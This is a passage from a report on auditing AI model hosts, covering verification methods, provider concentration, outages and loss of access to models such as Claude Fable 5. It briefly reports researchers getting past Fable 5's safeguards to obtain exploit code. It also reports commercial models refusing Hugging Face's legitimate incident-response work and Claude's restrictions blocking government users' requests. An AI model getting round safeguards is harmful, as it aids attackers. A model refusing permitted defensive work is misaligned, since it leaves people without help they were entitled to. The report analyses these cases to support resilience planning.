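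To verify a host, the tester sets a maximum distance and rejects any model beyond it. With all 40 prompts, this maximum can be set so that the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight prompts and about 120 queries, both rates are 10.6%. These error rates are low enough for deciding which hosts to investigate, but too high for accusing a host on this test alone. If 100 hosts are honest and five are cheating, the 40-prompt test would flag about seven honest hosts and four or five cheating ones.

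Error rates would probably be higher in a real audit. Bruckner measured them by comparing halves of the same data, whereas a tester usually has to compare one host with another. When the reference came from a different host, the chance that a genuine match scored closer than a false one fell from 97% to 88%. The false matches were also different models, so these results provide little evidence about detecting a host that runs the right model with coarser rounding.

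In 10 of 34 comparisons between two hosts of the same model, the distance was within the normal range for two different models. Even GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service differed by 0.39. Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone, because updated weights or rounding approved by the developer could explain the gaps. But the result fits earlier work that Bruckner cites, in which Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights.

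A host that has seen the 40 prompts could route them to the real model. Bruckner proposes rewording them for each audit, but nobody has yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. A host could also imitate the model's answers to any prompt of this kind, though doing this well would cost nearly as much as running the model. It could more easily escape detection by degrading only a small share of requests, say 5%, which would barely change the overall pattern. The method also doesn't work on models that always reason in private before they answer, which include some of the most capable ones.

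### Surprise audits with recorded scores

In the system that Guo and colleagues propose, the host has to keep records that an auditor can check later:

1. The host publishes a fingerprint (hash) of the full-precision model, which commits it to those weights without revealing them.
2. For every answer, the host records the scores from which it chose each token, and sends the customer a fingerprint of that record.
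3. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and, after receiving an answer, reveals its identity and demands a proof.
4. The host recomputes the answer at full precision, forcing the model to follow the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens have a large gap.

Step 4 forces the same tokens in both runs because a single tiny rounding difference could otherwise make the runs diverge, and the auditor would be comparing unrelated texts.

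Keeping the records slows the host's service by 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so the method is practical only because auditors ask for very few proofs. In experiments, the check flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from models running in the 8-bit format, and 42% to 99% of answers from substituted models. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. They tested only thousands of answers and saw no false alarms, so they derived this estimate from a statistical model of rare events.

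One proposal is to run 3,000 audits a day and tolerate up to three flags. An honest host would exceed that limit on fewer than one day in 10 million. If a host cheated on 10% of requests and the check caught only 1% of those, the host would exceed the limit on at least 30% of days, and its chance of going a month without exceeding it would be less than one in 40,000.

Guo and colleagues mainly assume that the host can't recognise the auditor's requests before it answers. They also assume that the host cheats to save money, and on at least 10% of requests. Under those conditions, they argue, inventing better scores won't help a cheating host, because producing scores closer to the real model's takes the computing time it wanted to save. The argument doesn't cover a host willing to spend money to tamper with answers. The prototype relies on protected hardware in the processor to produce its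 proofs, although the design would also accept purely cryptographic ones.

Accidental faults can be much rarer than 10%. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests and was as hard to detect in a single answer as 8-bit arithmetic was in the worst case, catching it with 95% probability would take about 29,000 audits. The method would probably also miss the chat-template mistakes in vLLM. The proof starts from the text that reaches the model, so a correct run on a garbled prompt would pass.

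### Recomputing a slice in protected hardware

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, which lets a customer have part of an answer recomputed on confidential computing hardware at the host's site. This hardware, described earlier as a way to protect weights, usually has too little memory to hold a large model, so AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers. As it answers, the host records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer fingerprints of them. The customer then picks a block, and the hardware recomputes only that block and compares the results, without the weights leaving the host.

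On two language models, the recording increased response time by 4% to 15% and used up to 4 megabytes per request. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds on an ordinary processor and needed no GPU.

The customer has to trust the protected hardware and keep its choice of block secret until the host has sent the fingerprints. If the host swaps the whole model, every block is wrong, so one check of an affected answer reveals the swap. If the host does this on 5% of requests, 95% detection takes 59 checks. Altering only half the blocks on those requests halves the chance that each check catches the host, and raises the number needed to 119. A cheating host therefore does best to alter as few blocks as possible, which removes most of the savings but still allows sabotage.

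Rounding gives attackers another way to cheat, because honest recomputation in BF16 produced errors large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's internal numbers. Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker would struggle to calculate such changes while a customer waits, but they still treat 32-bit arithmetic as the minimum for checking answers, since its honest errors are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Many hosts, however, run models in 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. AFTUNE's reported overheads probably don't include the overhead of switching to 32 bits, since its experiments used 16 by default.

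### A proof with every answer

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust special hardware, but they have required a huge amount of computation. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the computation by proving a random sample of the work behind each answer. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule. It then serves customers with its normal software, records what happened, and produces the proof in the background. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

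Song assumes that the host may be dishonest, generating many proofs in private and publishing only one that happens to miss the bad parts. The same sampling formula applies, but it has to allow for those retries. By default, the system is designed to catch a host that got at least half of the computation wrong. Each random sample then has at most a one-in-two chance of missing the errors, so the chance that all 105 samples miss is at most 2^−105. Even if the host tries 2^64 times, its chance of success is at most about 2^−41. The system draws 105 samples for each of three categories of work, or 315 in total.

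The default threshold of one half is the weak point, because a host can skip just under half the computation in a category, or replace just under half the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheats would exceed this threshold, since a host that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly all of that answer's computation wrong. A customer can ask for a threshold of 10%, but this takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

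Some cheats stay within the tolerance for rounding, whatever threshold is set. For example, a host could ignore the parts of a long document to which the model pays least attention. In Song's measurements on a small model, a host that knew exactly which parts to drop could save 12% to 15% of computation on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

False alarms don't seem to be a problem, since Song found none in about 3.8 million checks of honest computation. The time needed to generate proofs is a bigger obstacle. With 153 samples and a weaker guarantee, generating one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and frontier models are at least hundreds of times larger. Checking a proof is quick, taking about 10 milliseconds for one type.

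FlashProve-Next covers the prompt layout as well as the model, so a host that committed to the right chat template and then used another would fail the check. But if the host commits to a faulty template, every proof will still be valid. The same goes for the weights in all three systems that rely on published fingerprints. Someone who has the genuine model, usually the developer, needs to confirm that the host's fingerprint matches it.

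### Using the tests against overbilling

Hosts usually charge by the token, and many models write long hidden reasoning that customers pay for but never see. If a host adds 200 nonexistent tokens to the bill, the answer stays the same, so comparing texts can't reveal the overcharge. Bruckner found some leading services that counted about 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer while showing no reasoning. This is worth questioning, but hidden reasoning would explain it just as well.

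Guo and colleagues' audit can address inflated token counts because the proof has to account for every token on the bill. To charge for 1,200 tokens after generating 1,000, the host would have to present 200 extra steps as the work of the advertised model, and the scores for those steps wouldn't match. They show this mathematically but didn't test it in their experiments. If the host fills the gap with real text from a cheaper model, the audit treats it as model substitution. Song's proofs also cover the host's reported usage figures, subject to the same default threshold of one half.

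Neither system can detect whether the reasoning was necessary. A model that uses 5,000 reasoning tokens on a simple question will pass both tests, and the customer will owe for those tokens unless the contract sets a limit. The contract also has to set out how to resolve disputed token counts.

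## Dependence on a few providers

A customer who finds a host running a model badly can move to another host, but only if the other one is working and has room. *Provider concentration* is dependence on so few providers that nobody can absorb the failure of one. A company has this problem if it buys nearly all its computing from one or two providers. A whole sector can have it even when every company in it looks careful. For example, if a hundred banks each split their work between the same two clouds, the entire banking system depends on two providers. Providers also share inputs, such as a region's power grid, a login system or a chip factory. A fault in one of these can cause a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables supposedly independent providers together.

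### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest supplier's share of spending. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares every supplier's share and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Dividing 1 by H gives the *effective number* of suppliers. Four equal suppliers have an H of 0.25 and an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 85% of the business and the others have 5% each, the effective number is about 1.4.

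Both measures depend on what the auditor counts as a supplier. CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, made 57% of its purchases from its largest supplier in 2023 and 23% in 2025, according to the annual report quoted in *Primary documents*, a personal wiki. It had spread its orders among more of the companies that build NVIDIA's chips into servers, but every GPU it used was still NVIDIA's, because its contracts with customers required them.

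### Anthropic's suppliers also sell its models

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to describe its dependencies in its prospectus. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of the company's revenue came through Amazon and Google in 2025, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Reuters estimates that the two kept about 16 cents of every dollar. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of revenue came through cloud providers in the first nine months of 2026, so the dependence hasn't eased.

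Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its computing, collect many of its customers' payments, have invested tens of billions of dollars in it, and build competing models. Their shares carry no votes, according to the newsletter thezvi, so they probably influence Anthropic mostly through computing and sales. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers can see its prices and contract terms, which could affect how much computing they allot to it and how hard they sell Claude. The large clouds have already been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

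A list of Anthropic's suppliers would include Amazon only once, even though Amazon provides both machines and a sales channel. If relations with Amazon broke down, Anthropic could lose both in the same week, and the lost sales would make replacement machines harder to pay for.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which draws on a Fortune article, describes two ways Anthropic is responding to its dependence on a few providers. It has written software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will also lease capacity from partners that supply the buildings and power and operate the data centres. This makes Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but it also makes Anthropic depend on these partners, which can fail in different ways.

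### From $417 billion to $901 billion

Press reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $417 billion and $807 billion. The company's own latest total is $900.9 billion, in an amended prospectus it filed publicly with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 10 November.

The totals differ mainly because they count different things. The lower totals come from confidential drafts, including the one behind Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the deals named in the first public version of the filing, dated 26 October. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) report the totals that Anthropic filled in on 2 and 10 November.

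| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | Long-term commitments by early 2026, covering 3.5 gigawatts | Reuters |
| $518bn | Expected spending with six partners over a decade | Reuters |
| $542–567bn | The $417bn, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | UA.News |
| $782–807bn | Every named deal, mixing minimums, ceilings and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4bn | Purchase commitments and leases at 30 September, without deals that have no fixed price | National Law Review |
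| $900.9bn | The same kinds of commitment, including some signed after 30 September | Observer |

The $518 billion matches the sum of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI (now part of SpaceX), $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic owes the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts, which total $414 billion, almost regardless of how much it uses. They make up the 80% that Reuters describes as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

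About half of the $900.9 billion, an estimated $451.2 billion, is for leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by 30 September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of these leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. But the total leaves out deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in signed Anthropic computing contracts. This excludes data-centre leases, because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing and including both could count the same money twice.

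The split between providers is more useful than these totals, which don't measure how much of Claude would stop if one provider failed. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045.

### Anthropic beside OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from its suppliers and from announcements. The German article *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) lists its commitments by supplier and warns that many are upper limits. These commitments differ from OpenAI's spending plans, which *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July. Anthropic's figures below are from Tom's Hardware, except the Google figure, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* updates from the November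 filing.

| Provider | Main chips for Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | $161bn | None listed |
| Google | Google's TPUs | $121bn | None listed |
| SpaceX | NVIDIA | Up to $120.5bn | None listed |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium, among others | At least $110bn | $138bn |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA | At least $45bn | $250bn |
| Nscale | NVIDIA | Up to $45bn | None listed |
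| Lambda | NVIDIA | $41bn | None listed |
| Oracle | – | None listed | $300bn |
| CoreWeave | – | None listed | $22bn |
| Cerebras | – | None listed | $20bn |

By these figures, OpenAI has five suppliers but an effective number of 3.1, with three quarters of the money going to Oracle and Microsoft. Anthropic has seven suppliers and an effective number of 5.7, so its supplier base looks much less concentrated.

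Grouping Anthropic's deals by chip lowers the effective number to 2.7, assuming everything from Amazon is Trainium. The TPUs that Broadcom leases and those that Google rents out are the same chip family and account for 44% of the money. NVIDIA's chips account for another 39%. A fault in one chip family is a realistic worry, since two of the three faults that degraded Claude in August 2025 were on TPUs.

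Further down the supply chain, the number of providers is close to one. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the main AI chips of NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors that this concentration in Taiwan creates significant risks and that new factories elsewhere are at too early a stage to reduce it much. But installed chips would keep working if TSMC stopped production, so a halt would hurt growth and repairs over months, whereas a broken login system can stop a service in seconds.

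Amazon and Microsoft both supply computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that keeps Claude as a backup for ChatGPT may have both running on one provider's machines. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed computing contracts across the sector. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of that, and more than half of it goes to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

The suppliers also depend on their customers. OpenAI's contract could make up as much as 45% of Oracle's order backlog. On 4 December 2026, after a report that OpenAI's growth had stalled, Oracle's shares fell 9.4%. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle's other customers would have a host in financial trouble, much like Kettleby's in its second year.

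### Three outages and a drone strike

On 12 June 2025, a new policy with blank fields brought down much of Google Cloud. It crashed code that Google had added two weeks earlier to the system that checks whether each request has permission to proceed. Google's software copied the policy to every region within seconds, so backups in other regions didn't help. Most regions recovered within about three hours, but Google didn't close the incident for more than seven. The interface for Gemini on Vertex AI was among the services that failed. Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models, also failed for about two and a half hours because Cloudflare kept part of an internal storage system on an outside cloud.

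AWS had an outage on 20 October 2025 in Northern Virginia, its oldest region. Two automated programs that maintain internet addresses interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database blank. AWS restored the database in about three hours, but the system that starts new machines depended on the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down. AWS also warned that changes to access permissions might fail worldwide, because the service that manages them relied on the same region.

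On 18 November 2025, many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although neither the models nor the chips had failed. Cloudflare filters traffic for both websites. A change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that passes traffic along around the world. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and service was back to normal after nearly six. Switching from one chatbot to the other would not have helped a customer, and neither company would probably have appeared on the other's list of suppliers.

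Physical damage can also cause shared faults. In March 2026, drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. AWS divides its Emirates region into three zones, which are groups of buildings kept apart so that they don't fail together. Two of these zones were out of normal service at once, but AWS designs its main storage service to survive the loss of one.

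### What a second provider adds

Suppose a customer has two providers, and each is down for 0.1% of the year, or about 8.8 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.1% of 0.1% of the year, or about 32 seconds.

Engineers who study common-cause failures allow for the shared part by adding a fraction β, the share of each provider's downtime that comes from events affecting both. With u as the downtime of one provider:

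both down ≈ βu + ((1 − β)u)²

If β is 5%, shared outages contribute 26 minutes a year and coincidental overlaps add less than 30 seconds. The total is about 27 minutes, some 50 times the figure for fully independent outages. A third provider exposed to the same shared events would remove only the coincidental overlaps and leave the 26 minutes. The 5% is only an assumption, and customers can't find β in a contract, but it affects the result more than whether a provider promises 99.9% or 99.95% availability.

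The 27-minute figure also holds only if the surviving provider can take all the work. Suppose each provider has set aside 1,000 chips for the customer and 850 of them are busy. When one provider fails, work for 1,700 chips has to fit on 1,000, and 41% of it goes undone. Exactly one provider would be down for nearly 17 hours a year, so the customer would lose the equivalent of about 7.3 hours of full service, compared with 8.8 hours with a single provider. Without more spare chips, the second contract removes only a sixth of the loss.

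To be safe against losing any one of k equal providers, a customer with a peak demand of D has to buy

D × k / (k − 1)

To keep serving peak demand after losing any one provider, a customer that splits its work evenly needs total capacity of twice that demand with two providers, 1.5 times with three, and 1.25 times with five. It can't count on renting the extra chips during an outage, because other customers will want them too. If a cloud with 40% of the market failed while the others were running at 85% of capacity, their idle machines could take about a quarter of the displaced work.

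Spare capacity seems scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers wanted more computing than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times. Unlike its customers, a developer has a reserve in the computing it uses for training and other internal work. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool, so in an emergency it could pause a training run and use those chips to answer customers, provided that the surviving site holds a version of the weights that suits the chips there.

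### Which providers regulators call critical

Financial regulators have gone furthest in identifying providers that too many companies depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities use those registers to decide which providers are critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the dependent companies are, whether critical work relies on the provider, and how hard the provider would be to replace. They also count indirect reliance through subcontractors, such as a bank's use of a cloud through another supplier.

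The authorities published their first list of designated companies on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. The 19 companies include the data-centre operator Equinix, as well as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which all host frontier models or rent machines to the models' developers. Cloudflare isn't on the list, and neither are OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave or any inference provider. An insurer that uses the Azure-hosted version of Claude therefore relies on a designated company that owns the machines and an undesignated one that runs the model.

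A lead overseer can demand documents from a listed provider, inspect it and make recommendations. It can fine an uncooperative provider up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Providers are listed because their failure would be serious, so being listed doesn't certify good practice.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a provider as a "critical third party", after consulting the financial regulators, if the provider's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any providers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Designation under both regimes depends only on the financial sector's reliance on a provider, so a host that every hospital relied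 on could be left off both lists.

### The case for fewer hosts

Large clouds can spread the cost of guards, custom security hardware and round-the-clock monitoring over millions of customers, which a GPU cloud with 90 staff can't do. The breaches of autumn 2026 fit this argument but don't prove it, because nobody seems to have published breach rates by size of host, and a large cloud is also a more valuable target.

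Each added host also raises the risk of a leak. The table below compares that risk with the gain in availability, using the earlier figures of 99.9% availability, 5% shared outages and a made-up 2% yearly chance of a leak at each host.

| Hosts | All down at once, per year | Capacity to buy, compared with peak demand | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 1 times (no backup) | 2% |
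| 2 | 27 minutes | 2 times | 4% |
| 3 | 26 minutes | 1.5 times | 5.9% |
| 5 | 26 minutes | 1.25 times | 9.6% |

Nearly all the gain in availability comes from the second host. Adding more hosts after that mostly saves money on spare chips, but it raises the risk of a leak. The calculation assumes that all hosts are equally careful. If the second host had a 6% chance of a leak, the combined risk with two hosts would be about 8%, nearly as high as with five careful ones.

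A developer that already has two large hosts would probably benefit more from finding and removing what they share, such as a region, a login system or a traffic filter, than from adding a third host. It can also place older models with many hosts and the most dangerous ones with very few.

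## Losing access to compute or models

*Access risk* is the risk that a provider, developer or government withdraws or restricts a service that still works. An outage is a malfunction that the host's engineers want to fix as much as the customer does. After a withdrawal there is nothing to repair, so the customer has to wait for someone to reverse the decision. A second host helps when machines fail, but not when someone withdraws the model, because that decision can apply to every host that sells it.

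Customers can lose access for weeks or longer. The cloud outages of 2025 ended within a day, but a US government order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and the Pentagon's ban on Claude has no end date. Who decides to cut off access largely determines what a customer loses and which backups still work.

### Google's limit on Meta

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models*. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta encouraged its staff to use fewer tokens. Meta had been using Gemini for customer service, advertisers' chatbots, coding and scam detection, according to Thubron's *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI for customer service*. Both articles describe a limit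 on volume, although Thubron's headline uses the words "cut off".

The evidence fits a shortage of computing power better than rivalry, although Google and Meta compete for advertising and both build AI models. Other Google customers also got less than they wanted, but Meta, whose orders were unusually large, was affected most. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that limited computing power had held back the cloud business's growth, so Google was giving up revenue.

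In a shortage, the host still decides which customers go short, and it could favour those that aren't rivals. Auditors could check by comparing what share of each large customer's order the host filled. If it filled 90% of the orders from companies in other industries but only half of an equally large order from a competitor, rivalry would be the likelier explanation. Such figures don't seem to be public. Reserving capacity in advance helps against a shortage, but a customer worried about rivalry needs a host that doesn't compete with it.

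### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models kept working.

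Anthropic describes the order as an export control directive under national security authorities, but doesn't name a statute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered people in the United States.

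The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. That result is in Anthropic's interest, but outsiders could repeat the test because most of the models were on sale to the public. Amazon also sells Claude, so its research led to its own cloud customers losing a product they were using.

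The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A customer buying Fable 5 from two of those clouds would still have lost access under the order, and would have waited longer to get it back than a customer using Anthropic's own platforms.

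The order would have stopped far more work if companies had been using the model for a year. The model was only three days old, so few customers could have rebuilt important work around it, and they still had the older Claude models.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic passes these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A company that had validated Fable 5 for coding on 10 June needed to validate it again in July, because Opus 4.8 would now answer some of its requests.

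An auditor can ask whether a provider can limit an order's effects to the people the order names. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationalities, Americans might have kept access to the model, but every customer would have had to hand over identity documents.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a $200 million contract with Anthropic and ran Claude on classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that the department would drop Anthropic and label it a supply-chain risk. The formal determination followed on 3 March. No American company had received this label before, according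 to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth's announcement forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but his department later narrowed the ban to cover only work on defence contracts. Claude never stopped working for those contractors, but they lost the use of it because their customer prohibited it. An auditor who looks only at suppliers will miss this risk.

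The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differed. One statute defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that a company enforcing its terms of use in good faith didn't fit the definition, and set aside the designation made under that statute.

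The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority read manipulation to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, defence contractors have to keep Claude out of their work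 for the department.

The Department of War was also worried about losing access to Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, objects that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. It also asks whether the ruling would cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off an agency over unpaid bills.

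The department took longer than planned to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's deadline was 27 August, 181 days after the announcement, but later memos moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The department also allowed exemptions for work critical to national security. On 5 October, 220 days after the announcement, it told the BBC that it had stopped using the products.

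Some of that work was not technical. The Air Force, for example, took seven weeks to turn the department's April memo into an order less than a page long. Contractors then had to find out where they used Claude, which is hard when one company's software contains another's.

Accounts of the move also conflict. In September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of it on Maven, the military's main intelligence platform. But people who spoke to the BBC said Claude was built into Maven and still in use across the department in the week before the October statement. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

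### Refused during an emergency

A developer can also withhold its model from a single task while the customer's account stays open. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial models refused to help, so the staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2.

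To do this, they had to send the models the intruder's own commands and malicious code, which the commercial services blocked. Hugging Face says the work took hours with GLM-5.2 instead of the usual days. It hasn't named the models that refused, so outsiders can't check whether all of them still refuse.

Developers expect refusals like these and deliberately accept some. Fable 5's classifier blocks ambiguous requests, such as a search for security flaws, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model.

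A customer can test in advance whether its usual model will refuse to analyse an attack by sending it records from an old one and counting the refusals. If the model refuses too many, the customer could apply for a programme that gives vetted defenders a less restricted model. Vetted access would not protect the customer from a government order, since the June order also cut off the vetted users of Mythos 5.

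### Why developers and governments need this power

Letting every request like Hugging Face's through would help attackers as well as their victims. Hosted access also lets a developer cancel a criminal's account or withdraw a model that proves more dangerous than expected, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

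Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding but said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. Developers and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting one for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It would score jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. A published scale would let customers guess which discoveries might lead to them losing access to a model, though the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

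The argument over the Pentagon's ban is harder to settle. A military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can decide which lawful operations its product will support, but the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Its designation went further, extending to contractors' suppliers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court this would discourage developers from setting safeguards at all. If they are right, the designation could make AI less safe in general, even though the power behind it is meant to make military AI more dependable.

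### Timing a switch

Each of these decisions would have defeated a different backup.

| Decision | Backup that would have failed | Backup that would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Google's limit on Meta | More Gemini capacity from Google | Another developer's model on another host |
| The order on Fable 5 | Fable 5 on a second cloud | An older Claude model |
| The Pentagon's ban | Any Claude model on any host | Another developer's model |
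| Safety filters at Hugging Face | Another commercial model with similar filters | An open-weight model on its own machines |

An auditor can test a backup by blocking the customer's credential for its main model, with management's consent but without warning the staff, and timing how long they take to complete real work another way. Timing has to start when the credential stops working, so that it includes the search for forgotten programs that use the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

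The auditor also needs to measure how much work survives. If w is each task's share of the work and r is the share of the backup's answers that meet the usual standard, the surviving share is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant tests a backup from another developer and gets these results (all invented):

| Task | Share of work | Backup answers that meet the standard |
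|---|---|---|
| Summarising claims | 60% | 97% |
| Checking policy wording | 25% | 80% |
| Flagging possible fraud | 10% | 50% |
| Reading scanned forms | 5% | 0% |

The surviving share, R, is about 83%. If the backup's host can handle only 70% of the usual volume, R drops to 58% for a random mix of tasks, or 66% if the insurer sends the summaries first and then the policy checks.

The test should score finished work and not just the model's answers. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the government's models lacking tools such as agents and a connection to the inbox.

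The loss also depends on notice. If the switch takes t days and the customer gets n days' warning, the gap g without any service is t − n, or zero if the warning is longer than the switch. Over a withdrawal of T days, the customer loses the equivalent of

L = g + (1 − R)(T − g)

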